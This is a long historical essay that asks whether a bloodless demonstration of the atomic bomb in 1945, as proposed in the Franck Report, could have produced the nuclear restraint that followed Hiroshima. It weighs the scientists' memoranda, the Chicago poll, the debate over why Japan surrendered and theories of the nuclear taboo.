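# Could a bloodless atomic demonstration have produced the restraint that followed Hiroshima?

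## The 1945 proposal and the restraint that followed

On 6 and 9 August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Eight weeks before the first attack, seven scientists on the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the bomb, had urged their government to reveal it by setting one off on a desert or a barren island, with representatives of other nations watching and nobody killed. The government declined. Historians and political scientists have since asked whether such a demonstration could have led to the restraint of the following decades, or whether governments held back because they knew what the bomb had done to two cities full of people. Some people who worry about artificial intelligence now ask a similar question about staged tests of dangerous AI behaviour, which researchers hope will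 persuade governments before anyone gets hurt.

A good deal turns on what the seven scientists actually proposed, and on which sort of restraint one has in mind.

### The memorandum of 11 June

The seven worked at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory. By then the laboratory had finished its main tasks, and some of its scientists had begun to think about what nuclear weapons would mean after the war, as von Hippel and Yoshida recount in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb’s power* (2016). A decision by the Interim Committee in Washington gave them a reason to hurry. The committee advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on how to use the bomb in wartime and what atomic policy to follow afterwards, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. On 1 June it concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without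 warning. The physicist Arthur Compton brought the news to Chicago, where a committee then formed under James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) gives this sequence of events.

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) is sixteen pages long and dated 11 June. Eugene Rabinowitch drafted it and later credited Franck and the physicist Leo Szilard with its emphasis on not using the bomb in Japan. Franck took it to Washington on 12 June, but one of Stimson's aides told him, falsely, that Stimson was away, and he had to leave it with an assistant. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History considers it uncertain that Stimson ever saw the report, but von Hippel and Yoshida write that he responded by asking four senior scientists for their view.

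Franck and colleagues thought secrecy could protect the United States for a few years at most. British scientists already knew the basic facts, French physicists could catch up quickly, and Soviet physicists had understood the implications of nuclear power in 1940. The United States could not control the supply of uranium either, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and would very probably find some at home. Nor would building more and better bombs make America safe. A rival who expected to lose the race would have more reason to strike first, and the United States was an unusually good target because its industry and people were concentrated in a few metropolitan districts. Without an international agreement, the only protection they could see was to disperse the country's major cities and industries, which they admitted would be staggeringly difficult.

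So an agreement had to come, and soon. Without one, they wrote, the race would be on "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the bomb's existence. Other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw even. (By "demonstration" they meant in that sentence any first revelation, a bombing included. An explosion on an empty island would have started the clock too.)

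The committee was more hopeful that other governments would want an agreement. Britain, France and the smaller European states had no defence against such a weapon. The Soviet Union had room to disperse its factories, but its leaders too would shudder at the sudden loss of Moscow and Leningrad. The committee saw the obstacle as "only lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement". How the world first learned of the bomb therefore mattered a great deal, because it would give other governments their first evidence of how the bomb's owner behaved. A country that built the weapon in secret and dropped it without notice would have trouble convincing anybody that it now wished to abolish it. The committee put this more bluntly in a sentence that a censor later blotted out. Wellerstein (2012) found the original and made out the words under the ink, and he reported them in an update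 added two years later to *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*. The committee feared that other nations would come to regard America "as a nascent Germany", though he is slightly unsure of the word "nascent".

The Franck Report therefore proposed a demonstration before representatives of all the United Nations, which in June 1945 meant the wartime alliance against the Axis powers. America could then tell them, "You see what weapon we had but did not use", and offer to renounce the bomb and join in supervising it. The proposal treated Japan as a possible target, not as a spectator. Once the allies had seen the weapon, Franck and his colleagues would have accepted its use on Japan if the United Nations and American public opinion approved, perhaps after an ultimatum to surrender or to evacuate a certain region. Other nations would then share the responsibility, which they saw as an advantage.

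The premise about trust is the weakest part of the argument. If Soviet leaders wanted their own bomb whatever America did, a considerate introduction would have changed little, and von Hippel and Yoshida suspect as much, citing Stalin's paranoia. The committee had allowed for this possibility in a part of the memorandum that readers tend to forget. If effective international control looked unlikely, its members wrote, bombing Japan would be a mistake, and so might an early demonstration of any kind, because either would prove to rivals that the bomb worked. American plants would soon be able to turn common isotopes of uranium and thorium into bomb material, which would yield a substantial stockpile in five or six years. The committee thought it better to stay silent until then and let others join the race reluctantly, on guesswork. It also had doubts about this advice. Congress might not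 pay for the work without a demonstration, enough might leak to start the race anyway, and a secret programme would itself breed distrust once other governments confirmed that it existed.

The famous proposal was therefore conditional. Franck and colleagues recommended it to those who believed international control was within reach, and something close to its opposite to those who did not. This logic was harder to see in the first published version, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* of May 1946. Wellerstein lists the changes that Manhattan Project officials required, including the deletion of the sentence that called the manner of revealing the bomb "of great, perhaps fateful importance". He could find no technical reason for cutting it.

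### What the Scientific Panel judged

The War Department consulted the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel, made up of Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer. They answered on 16 June in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). They knew that the advocates of a demonstration hoped to outlaw atomic weapons, but they considered whether a demonstration would end the war, and they could think of none that would. Von Hippel and Yoshida point out that this changed the proposed demonstration's audience from the allied governments to Tokyo. The Interim Committee agreed with the Panel on 21 June, according to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office.

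The Panel did address the postwar question. Compton and the other members recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon before it was used. They also leaned towards the view of some of their colleagues that military use would itself improve international prospects, but they gave this view half a sentence and no argument. Their verdict was a judgement about Japanese surrender, so it is not a finding that the Chicago plan would have failed to bring about international control.

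### Four counterfactuals

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if an earlier event had gone differently. "What if America had demonstrated the bomb?" covers at least four counterfactuals, and writers switch between them without saying so.

| Course of events | What other governments learn | Atomic attack on a city in 1945? | Standing in the Franck Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, no wartime use | Allied witnesses see an explosion in the summer of 1945 | No | The main proposal, if approval for bombing never comes |
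| Demonstration, then use on a city | The same, followed by news of a destroyed city | Yes | Allowed, with allied and public approval |
| Demonstration after the war | Witnesses see an explosion in peacetime | No | Fits the advice to delay |
| Continued secrecy | Rumour and guesswork, for some years | No | The advice if control looks unlikely |

Only the first and third courses bear on whether a demonstration alone could have led to restraint. The second still involves mass casualties, so it bears instead on whether warning and consent would have made the allies, particularly Moscow, more willing to negotiate. Anyone who argues that America should have shown Japan the bomb first and attacked if Japan fought on is defending a version of the second course, which would still have left the world with the memory of a destroyed city.

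After a bloodless demonstration during the war, people would still have died by other means until Japan surrendered, and how long that would have taken is disputed. A demonstration after the war would have avoided this problem, but the witnesses would no longer have been allies fighting a common enemy.

Continued secrecy is the least stable of the four. The committee estimated that it could last only a few years. Other governments would then learn of the bomb when they were more suspicious and perhaps had bombs of their own, and its first use might have come in a war between two nuclear powers. Compton had a similar concern when he forwarded the memorandum to Stimson's office. In his covering letter, quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he objected that if the bomb went unused in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next.

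### Three kinds of restraint

"Restraint" is just as ambiguous. It can mean not using nuclear weapons in war, limiting the size of arsenals, or placing atomic energy under international control, with an authority above individual states supervising the material used to make bombs.

Franck and colleagues were mainly concerned with international control of atomic weapons, and they didn't trust signed agreements alone to achieve it. An international board might ration uranium ore, with resident agents at the mines, so that no country received enough to separate bomb material on a large scale. Or states might produce freely while inspectors accounted for every pound of uranium. Producers could also dilute the purified isotopes so that nobody could make a weapon from them without two or three years of further work.

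Nothing like this came about. The Baruch Plan, the American plan of 1946 for international control, failed at the United Nations. The nearest later arrangement, the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968, is much weaker. As Tannenwald explains in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005), it forbids most states to acquire nuclear weapons but lets five keep theirs, on the understanding that they will eventually disarm.

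Arsenals grew enormously. The American one peaked at 31,700 weapons in 1966 and the Soviet one at more than 40,700 in 1986 (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). The Federation of American Scientists' *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (2020) puts the global peak at about 70,300, also in 1986. Treaties between Washington and Moscow eventually brought limits, and the numbers fell steeply in the 1990s. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that nine states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. It adds that the total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired weapons, and that New START, which capped their strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

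Non-use is the one kind of restraint that has held throughout. Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* calls it the most important phenomenon of the nuclear age and stresses how few people expected it. The Chicago committee assumed that safety from nuclear war would come through control, and that an arms race without control would probably lead to war. The arms race went ahead without control, but it has so far not led to nuclear war.

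The Chicago plan proposed a demonstration to win international control, whereas the restraint that people now credit to Hiroshima is non-use. A demonstration might have failed to win control and still have encouraged non-use, or the reverse. Von Hippel and Yoshida treat the two separately. They think a demonstration and an offer of control would perhaps not have helped to forestall the arms race, and that non-use in 1945 would perhaps not have created as strong a taboo as the horror of the two cities did. They offer no evidence for the second judgment and concede that nobody will ever know. The worst case for the Chicago plan is that both judgments are right, because the world would then have had the same arms race and a weaker inhibition against using the weapons it produced.

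### Taboo and tradition

There are two main ways to describe that inhibition. The first is the nuclear taboo, which Tannenwald defines as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. She insists that the taboo is the belief that such use is wrong, not the behaviour of avoiding it. In the taboo's mature form, people hardly consider such use. The taboo covers small battlefield weapons as well as large ones, and no general legal ban supports it. It is a bright line, and the consequences of crossing it are unknown.

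The rival description is a tradition of non-use. Here leaders hold back from prudence, because of the precedent they would set, and for the sake of their reputation, without any moral prohibition. Realists, the school of international relations that explains events by power and interest, doubt that a taboo adds anything to prudent behaviour of this sort. (The word "tradition" also has a looser sense. An article on India and Pakistan that the Indian disarmament group CNDP has republished uses it for the bare record of non-use, whatever the explanation.)

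The weapons would stay unused under either description, so the record alone cannot settle which is right. But the answer affects whether a demonstration could have produced the same restraint. A well-instrumented explosion on an island might have shown what the weapon could do, which is all that prudence requires, but moral revulsion seems to require victims, or at least a vivid sense of them. Even after Hiroshima, that revulsion was slow to take hold. Tannenwald notes that in 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, still predicted that the world would come to accept the use of nuclear weapons. The deaths in Japan may have contributed to a settled taboo, but they did not produce one by themselves.

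### The deaths in Hiroshima and Nagasaki

Nobody knows exactly how many people the bombs killed. The Radiation Effects Research Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Atomic-bomb Survivor Research Program* gives 90,000 to 166,000 deaths in Hiroshima and 60,000 to 80,000 in Nagasaki within two to four months, or 150,000 to 246,000 in total, out of populations of about 345,000 and 260,000. The ranges are wide because military personnel records burned or were lost, entire families died and left no one to report their deaths, and an unknown number of forced labourers were present. The foundation's *A Brief Description* (2014) gives more than 110,000 deaths in Hiroshima and more than 70,000 in Nagasaki by the end of December 1945.

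Early estimates of the dead were often much lower than today's. WSMR Museum's *Special Mission 16* (2024) collects those for Nagasaki, including a 1949 figure of 23,753 from Japan's Economic Stabilization Board, about a third of the present number. The city's own records committee counted 73,884 in 1950, but an estimate from 1966 was still only 36,000. A president or newspaper reader of the 1950s could easily have found a figure that was far too small, so the actual scale of the killing may not explain their caution.

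Some deaths also came late. Among people who received roughly the dose of radiation that kills half of those exposed, deaths from bleeding and infection peaked about a month after the bombings, according to the Radiation Effects Research Foundation. Witnesses on a barren island would have seen the flash and the blast damage, but not these later deaths.

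## The case for and against a demonstration in 1945

Some of the people who knew about the bomb in 1945 thought this gap between seeing an explosion and seeing its victims would make a demonstration useless. They predicted that governments would give up nothing important after seeing an explosion over an empty island, but might if a city were destroyed. Others predicted that destroying a city would ruin any chance of agreement. Most of them put their views in writing before 6 August, so we have an unusually good record of what they expected, though their expectations may have been wrong.

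### Why some scientists wanted the world to see a city destroyed

Compton made two objections when he sent the Franck Report to Stimson's office on 12 June. He said the committee had ignored "the probable net saving of many lives", as the Atomic Heritage Foundation quotes him. He also thought that governments might never accept the "national sacrifices" that lasting security required unless they first saw "a military demonstration", by which he meant an attack. He didn't name the sacrifices, but they likely included inspectors in uranium mines and a board above national governments. If so, he and Franck wanted much the same settlement but disagreed about what would frighten governments into accepting it.

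Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, took the argument further in early July, when Szilard asked for his support against using the bomb on Japan. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, Teller (1945) wrote that he saw no chance of outlawing any one weapon, because the more decisive a weapon was, the more surely states would use it in a real conflict, whatever they had signed. He thought humanity's slim chance of survival lay in getting rid of war, so ordinary people had to learn the facts and understand that they would not survive another one. He wrote that for this purpose "actual combat use might even be the best thing".

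Teller's remark is tentative, and most of his letter is about his wish for the government to lift secrecy and his view that scientists had no special right to decide how to use what they had built. A demonstration in front of reporters would also have put the facts before the public, and he didn't explain why it would have done so less well than using the bomb in combat. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, he later claimed that Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating Szilard's petition. If that is true, the letter may reflect Oppenheimer's opinion as much as Teller's.

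James Conant, the president of Harvard and a member of the Interim Committee, seems to have held the view most firmly, though the clearest evidence comes from after the war. In February 1947 Stimson told the broadcaster Raymond Swing what Conant had written to him. According to Stimson, one of Conant's main reasons for advising use of the bomb was that nothing else would awaken the world to the need to abolish war, and that no technical demonstration could take the place of the real horror. By then Conant was defending the decision, and he had encouraged Stimson to write the *Harper's Magazine* article that became its best-known justification. In January 1947 he also told Stimson that the Russians would eventually accept international control if they believed America had plenty of bombs and would use them without hesitation, but they never accepted it.

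The earliest version of the argument came from Szilard. On 14 January 1944 he wrote to Vannevar Bush, who headed the American wartime research effort, that peace would be impossible if two powers had the bomb at once, unless they were joined in a permanent political union. He concluded that somebody had to control every uranium deposit in the world, by force if necessary. He thought politicians were unlikely to agree to this unless the bomb had been used before the war ended and its power to destroy had "deeply penetrated the mind of the public". Hargittai, in *Leo Szilard*, takes this to mean that Szilard wanted people to see the destruction so that the world might stop developing such weapons.

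When Szilard wrote the letter in January 1944, Germany was still fighting and he feared a German bomb, so he wasn't recommending an attack on a nearly beaten Japan. "Used" could conceivably include an explosion on waste ground, although "used in this war" more naturally means against an enemy. Still, Szilard evidently doubted, seventeen months before he signed the Franck Report, that an unused bomb would persuade anybody.

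### What the opponents of a surprise attack expected

Hargittai recounts that Szilard began to change his mind after Germany surrendered in May 1945. In a draft letter to the Secretary of War that summer, Szilard warned that bombing Japan would set off an arms race with Russia. He thought that within ten years other countries might have bombs weighing less than a ton, each able to destroy ten to twenty square miles of a city. He wrote that the government would want to demonstrate the bomb to the world sooner or later, but he left the date open. Some people thought Russia would be easier to deal with later, while others thought delay would breed distrust.

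Szilard told colleagues in a covering note that his petition to President Truman, which seventy scientists signed, rested on purely moral considerations. Although people remember him as the leading advocate of holding back, he conceded that anyone could produce many arguments from expediency on either side, and wrote that a short petition was no place to settle them.

*Szilard petition* (Szilard, 1945) asked Truman to publish the terms that Japan could expect and give it an opportunity to surrender, but did not ask for a demonstration. The draft of 3 July said that if Japan still refused, America might have to re-examine its position. By 17 July the text conceded that America might "find itself forced to resort to the use of atomic bombs". The Atomic Heritage Foundation describes this demand as more moderate than Szilard's original one, which was not to use the bomb under any circumstances.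 The petition also warned that a country that set the precedent of using atomic bombs might open the door to an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale.

Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy and a member of the Interim Committee, dissented from its advice in a memorandum of 27 June. He wanted to give Japan two or three days' warning. He suspected that the Japanese government was looking for a way to surrender, and he proposed that American emissaries meet its representatives on the Chinese coast after the coming Allied conference. The emissaries could explain Russia's position, say something about the bomb, and pass on any assurances Truman was willing to give about the emperor. Bard doubted that anybody in America could estimate the plan's chances very accurately, and he wrote that the only way to find out was to try it.

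The best-known opponents wanted different things. Franck and his colleagues wanted a demonstration before allied witnesses to promote international control, Bard wanted a warning, and Szilard's petition asked for published surrender terms. Counting them all as supporters of a demonstration overstates how popular the proposal was.

### The Panel's answer and Lawrence's doubts

The Scientific Panel had to choose between these views in its report of 16 June. Compton and colleagues accepted that the first use of the bomb should promote "a satisfactory adjustment of our international relations" and that scientists had an obligation to help save American lives. They reported that their colleagues' proposals ranged from "a purely technical demonstration" to whatever military use would best induce surrender. According to the Panel, those who favoured military use cared more about preventing war than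 about eliminating one particular weapon, which is also the reasoning in Teller's letter.

The Panel was closer to this second group. "We can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war," it concluded, and it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". In the next paragraph, which people who quote these words often leave out, the four physicists disclaimed any "special competence" in the political, social and military problems that atomic power would bring. They were right to do so, because whether a demonstration would move the Japanese cabinet was a question about Japanese politics, and the Panel had no expert on Japan and no access to the intercepted Japanese messages that might have helped.

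Only Oppenheimer signed the report, "For the Panel", and the four may not have agreed as fully as that suggests. On 9 August, the day of the Nagasaki bombing, the physicist Karl Darrow wrote to his friend Lawrence to record what Lawrence had told him, in case anybody later criticised Lawrence over the bombing. Darrow wrote that Lawrence had favoured a demonstration and had argued about it with the other scientists for about an hour. Lawrence replied on 17 August, just after Japan had surrendered. He remembered perhaps ten minutes of discussion, and said Oppenheimer had argued hardest that only destroying a city would be convincing.

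It's hard to know which account to trust. Darrow's was second-hand, but he wrote it before the surrender had made the bombing look like a success. Lawrence had been in the room, but by 17 August he had less reason to want to be known as a doubter. Compton recalled in his memoir *Atomic Quest* (1956) that Lawrence was the last of the four to give up hope of finding an alternative, which partly supports Darrow. Most likely Lawrence raised the idea, pressed it for a while and then gave way.

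When the Interim Committee accepted the Panel's advice, it also repeated its own recommendation of a "dual target", quoted in Teaching American History's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*. A dual target was a military installation or war plant with homes or other easily damaged buildings around it, so the committee's plan included destroying houses.

### The Chicago poll

On 12 July Farrington Daniels, the director of the Metallurgical Laboratory, polled 150 of its scientists at Compton's request. Each chose one of five ways to use the new weapon. Compton and Daniels published the results in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1948.

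| Course of action | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing a prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
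| Make no military use of the bomb, but demonstrate it publicly | 16 | 11% |
| Keep everything as secret as possible and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

The poll's meaning depends almost entirely on how the 69 people who chose the most popular answer, "a military demonstration in Japan", understood that phrase. The ballot did not define it. It could mean a burst over a bay or a forest, or perhaps over an evacuated base, but it could also mean an attack on a real target, which is what Compton had meant by "military demonstration" a month earlier. If the 69 had a bloodless display in mind, 83 per cent of the scientists wanted some sort of demonstration before or instead of full use, but if they understood the phrase as Compton had, 61 per cent wanted to attack Japan without a bloodless display.

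Compton reported the result to the Manhattan Project's district engineer, Colonel Kenneth Nichols, on 24 July, and said that the favoured option coincided with his own preference. He could say this in good conscience because the option's wording was loose enough to roughly fit what happened in August, when America bombed Hiroshima, waited three days and bombed Nagasaki. Most of the 69 who chose it probably didn't have this in mind, since "full use" was supposed to come later and destroying a city is hard to distinguish from full use. But nobody asked them what they meant, so the poll can't be counted as a vote for either a bloodless demonstration or an attack.

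The other answers are worded more clearly. Only 19 of the 150 chose an option that ruled out using the bomb on Japan during the war. The other 87 per cent were prepared to accept full use, either immediately or after Japan had refused another chance to surrender.

### Practical objections

After the war, officials who had opposed a demonstration listed several practical reasons.

In his *Harper's* article of February 1947, Stimson wrote that nothing would have damaged the effort to obtain surrender more than a warning or demonstration followed by a dud. The Trinity test of 16 July had shown that the plutonium design worked on a tower in New Mexico, but not that a bomb dropped from an aircraft would explode at the right height. The army could have avoided relying on the untried air-drop mechanism by repeating the tower test in front of witnesses. A second tower test could still have failed,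 but the army would have been repeating something it had just done successfully.

James Byrnes, Truman's representative on the Interim Committee and soon afterwards his Secretary of State, feared that the Japanese would move Allied prisoners of war to any place named in advance. Compton feared that Japanese aircraft might attack while the crew were making final adjustments to a complicated device. Both objections assume a demonstration over Japan at a place announced in advance. They don't apply to a demonstration in the desert or on a barren island, which the Franck Report proposed, or to a burst over Japan without warning.

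But each way around these difficulties would have weakened the demonstration. If America had announced the place, the audience would have been watching, but Japanese fighters might have attacked the aircraft. Without notice, the aircraft would have been safer, but the right people might have missed the explosion. Moving the explosion to New Mexico would have solved both problems, but a few Japanese observers would have had to travel through enemy territory and then convince a hostile army at home that they had not seen a trick. The critics identified a real trade-off between safety and persuasion, but none of their objections shows that a demonstration was impossible.

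Stimson's remaining objection was that America had "no bombs to waste". In early August it had two. A third, a plutonium bomb, would have been ready by 17 or 18 August, about a week ahead of the original estimate of the 24th. If America had used the first bomb for a demonstration on 6 August and the second on a city on 9 August, a second city would have been safe for eight or nine days longer. With a few more weeks, America could have had several bombs instead of the one used on Hiroshima. On 19 July Oppenheimer suggested to General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, that the uranium in that bomb could be used in several "composite" cores of uranium and plutonium.

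At a White House meeting on 18 June, according to minutes reproduced by Teaching American History, General George Marshall told Truman that the invasion of Kyushu, the southernmost of Japan's main islands, should begin on 1 November. He warned that if it started much later, bad weather might delay the campaign by up to six months. A fortnight's delay in August would not have affected the November date, though more people would have died in the fighting across Asia and under the conventional bombing of Japan. Still, the shortage of bombs resulted mostly from the decision to use both as soon as they were ready.

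### Tokyo Bay or a forest

Von Hippel and Yoshida describe two possible demonstrations near Tokyo. One is a night-time burst over Tokyo Bay. A bomb over the middle of the bay would have exploded about 7.5 kilometres from shore, which they judge far enough to cause no damage on land, though it might have hit a few fishing boats or coastal ships. Oppenheimer had told the Interim Committee on 31 May that an atomic explosion would be a tremendous sight, with a brilliant glow rising 10,000 to 20,000 feet.

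One weakness of a demonstration is that the sight would have been brief. Von Hippel and Yoshida write that the light from a 20-kiloton fireball would peak about 1.5 seconds after detonation and fall to a tenth of its peak by about 8 seconds. The flash may have been even shorter. Glasstone and Dolan's *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1977) puts peak brightness at roughly 0.0417 × W^0.44 seconds after detonation, where W is the yield in kilotons, or about 0.16 seconds for 20 kilotons. On either figure, only officials who happened to be looking would have seen the flash at its brightest, and some of them might have been blinded. By morning the bay would have looked as it had the day before.

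A demonstration over a forest would at least have left lasting damage that Japanese officers could have inspected. Wooded mountains lay within 50 kilometres of Tokyo, close enough for the flash to be visible from the capital. Von Hippel and Yoshida estimate that the bomb would have felled and burned trees over an area 3 kilometres in diameter. They compare this with the forest in Siberia that a falling space rock flattened in 1908, where scorched and broken trees were visible for decades.

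A circle of felled trees 3 kilometres wide would have covered about 7 square kilometres. On the night of 9 March, American bombers had burned nearly 16 square miles of Tokyo, or 41 square kilometres, and killed around 90,000 people. A Japanese general walking through the felled trees would have seen about a sixth of the area that one conventional raid had destroyed in his own capital. He would have had to believe that a single aircraft had done this, and then consider how many more such bombs America had. Franck and colleagues themselves doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will, because the bombs would be fairly small and inefficient and the big cities were already in ashes.

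Von Hippel and Yoshida think that a burst over a forest near Tokyo could "possibly" have done as much to end the war as the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. That seems a fair judgement, partly because it's unclear how much the bombing of the two cities did. The cities are about 700 and 950 kilometres from Tokyo, and Japan's leaders learned of their destruction through the army. According to von Hippel and Yoshida, the army's reports to its own leadership were accurate, but the leadership played down the threat and reportedly told the cabinet that the Hiroshima bomb might have been a conventional one. It also advised the public that white cloth would protect them from the flash. Ministers could not so easily have dismissed an explosion they had seen from their own windows.

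### Why Japan surrendered

America bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. The Soviet Union, which had been neutral, declared war on Japan on 8 August and invaded Manchuria within hours, and America bombed Nagasaki on the 9th. In the early hours of 10 August Emperor Hirohito sided with the ministers who wanted peace, and Japan then offered to surrender.

Tsuyoshi Hasegawa argues in *Racing the Enemy* (2005) that the Soviet attack did more than the bombs to make Japan surrender. Japan's leaders had hoped that Moscow would mediate and get them better terms, and the invasion ended that hope. Von Hippel and Yoshida tend to agree with him. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had already said, in the paper that Marshall read aloud on 18 June, that Russian entry might well be the decisive blow that forced Japan to surrender, then or soon after an American landing.

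Richard Frank reaches the opposite conclusion in *Downfall* (1999). He argues that neither the army's leaders nor the emperor grasped at first how badly the defence of Manchuria was going, so the invasion can't have been decisive. When the emperor gave his reasons on 10 August, he cited collapsing morale at home, inadequate preparations against an invasion of Japan, and the destructiveness of the atomic and conventional bombing, but did not mention the Soviet Union. On 14 August he mentioned both the enemy's "scientific power" and the Soviet attack. In his broadcast the next day he mentioned a "new and most cruel bomb" but not the Soviet attack. He also left out Soviet entry when he listed his concerns in a private statement dictated some months later.

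Frank's argument is stronger on what the emperor said. But on 17 August the emperor issued a separate message to his soldiers and sailors that gave the Soviet entry into the war as a reason for stopping and didn't mention the bomb. He seems to have chosen his reasons to suit his listeners. A miraculous new weapon was also a more comfortable explanation for a defeated government than years of military failure. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey complicated the question further in 1946 by concluding that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and in all probability by 1 November, even without the atomic bombs, the Soviet attack or any plan to invade.

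A demonstration alone would probably have failed to end the war on either account. Frank argues that it took ruined cities, together with the blockade and the threat of invasion, to bring the emperor to act, so a burned forest would probably not have been enough. Hasegawa argues that even Hiroshima was not enough. His account still gives the bloodless course its best chance, because it implies that the war might have ended without an atomic attack. Stalin had told Truman in July that he would be ready to fight Japan by the middle of August. A demonstration early in August, followed by the Soviet invasion and a few weeks of patience, could have brought surrender with both cities intact, although the demonstration itself would have contributed almost nothing.

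### After a failed demonstration

That chance depended on American patience, and there is little sign of any. The Interim Committee had twice recommended using the bomb without warning, and nobody seems to have suggested a demonstration to Truman. His advisers also had alarming casualty figures for an invasion. On 18 June Admiral William Leahy pointed out that the troops on Okinawa had suffered 35 per cent casualties and suggested applying this rate to Kyushu. Marshall gave the assault force there as 766,700, which at that rate meant about 268,000 killed, wounded and missing. In his paper, Marshall was much more hopeful. He expected casualties in the first thirty days to be no higher than in the campaign on Luzon in the Philippines, where there had been 31,000 American casualties. Even so, a president with a second bomb ready would have found it hard to explain why he was not using it.

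A demonstration might have made it harder to bomb a city afterwards. By staging one, America would have admitted that the bomb was no ordinary weapon, and a later attack on a city might have looked like carrying out a blackmailer's threat. This argument deserves some weight, but the Allies had already made a similar threat. In the Potsdam Declaration of 26 July, they promised "the utter devastation of the Japanese homeland" if Japan fought on, without mentioning the atomic bomb, and eleven days later America destroyed Hiroshima. Officials in Washington were not greatly embarrassed about having threatened first.

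A demonstration in the summer of 1945 would therefore most likely have delayed the bombing of a city by a week or two. Nobody could then have credited any later restraint to the demonstration alone.

For no city to be destroyed, either Japan would have had to surrender quickly for other reasons, or American leaders would have had to refuse to use the bomb even after the demonstration had failed. In the second case, a government willing to hold back its only decisive weapon while its soldiers were dying would already have had a stronger inhibition against nuclear use than Truman's government had. The demonstration might then have had very little to do with any restraint that government showed in the 1950s.

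### Interested forecasters

Nearly everyone who made these predictions had something at stake. The members of the Panel had spent years helping to build the bomb. An article in CERN Courier portrays Compton and Oppenheimer as go-betweens for colleagues who wanted to deny America and Britain the political advantage of being the only countries with the bomb and politicians such as Byrnes who wanted that advantage. Szilard had helped to start the project and was now trying to stop the bomb from being used. Having a stake doesn't make any of them wrong, but it is a reason to be careful with confident statements about what the world would learn.

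Some scientists sincerely believed, before anybody had died, that the public would have to see the bomb used. Szilard said so in a letter of January 1944, as did Compton in June 1945 and Teller in July. Conant's remarks of 1947 might be a justification invented afterwards to make the deaths seem worthwhile, but the earlier letters cannot be.

These scientists were poor forecasters. Compton hoped that an attack would persuade nations to make sacrifices for lasting security, but they did not sacrifice enough to put atomic energy under international control. Teller was sure that states would use a decisive weapon in any real conflict, yet America fought long wars in Korea and Vietnam without using nuclear weapons. Both men expected the destruction of a city to teach the world something, but they were mistaken about what it would learn. Szilard's petition warned that the first use would open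 an era of devastation, but there has been no second nuclear war so far. Franck and his colleagues expected a surprise attack to ruin the prospects for international control, which did fail but might well have failed anyway. None of them foresaw an uncontrolled arms race without another nuclear war.

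## Historians and theorists on whether restraint needed Hiroshima

Unlike the forecasters of 1945, later writers know that no state went on to use the bomb again. But they have only one history to study, and the few who have asked directly whether non-use depended on the deaths in Japan have answered in a sentence or two, usually hedged. Theories of non-use are more helpful, although their authors were mostly answering other questions. Each theory describes a series of causes, and one can ask which of them depended on people having died.

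### The direct verdicts

Alex Wellerstein, the historian who recovered the censored line in the Franck Report, leans cautiously towards Compton's side. He partly agrees with the scientists who thought it better to use the small, crude bombs of 1945 on people because much bigger ones were coming. He asks what anyone would point to, without the two cities, when explaining why nuclear weapons should stay unused. He adds that it took the Holocaust for the world to mostly renounce genocide, and that it may have taken Hiroshima and Nagasaki to establish the nuclear taboo. He doesn't claim to know this. People who had never seen a bombed city might have thought the weapon either more or less impressive than it was.

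The case for using the bomb on people early assumes that people are careless about dangers they haven't seen. It would be much weaker if they had found the bomb more impressive before they saw its effects. People can also fear an untried weapon more than the facts justify, and some facts about Hiroshima made the bomb look survivable. Even on the highest estimate of deaths, about half the people in the city survived. The comparison with genocide is weaker still, because horror may help to establish a prohibition without ensuring that anyone will obey it. In Rwanda in 1994, half a century after the Holocaust, killers murdered hundreds of thousands of people.

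Von Hippel and Yoshida's "perhaps not" was a doubt only about whether non-use in 1945 would have created as strong a taboo. Even if they are right, a weaker taboo might have been enough, because a taboo only has to outweigh the temptation to use the weapon. Nobody knows how much stronger the actual taboo was than it needed to be.

The strongest claim that restraint needed Hiroshima is also the most poorly sourced. Sky History's *What if Hiroshima and Nagasaki never happened?* quotes Tannenwald as saying that fear of terrible consequences inhibited American leaders after 1945, and that this inhibition would not have existed without a first use on Japan. Sky History gives no source for the quotation, which is more categorical than her scholarly work on the subject. In her 1999 article on the taboo, Tannenwald called its origin an extremely important issue but set it aside for lack of space.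 When she took it up in 2005, she wrote that the apparent success of the bombings "could easily have set a precedent for greater use".

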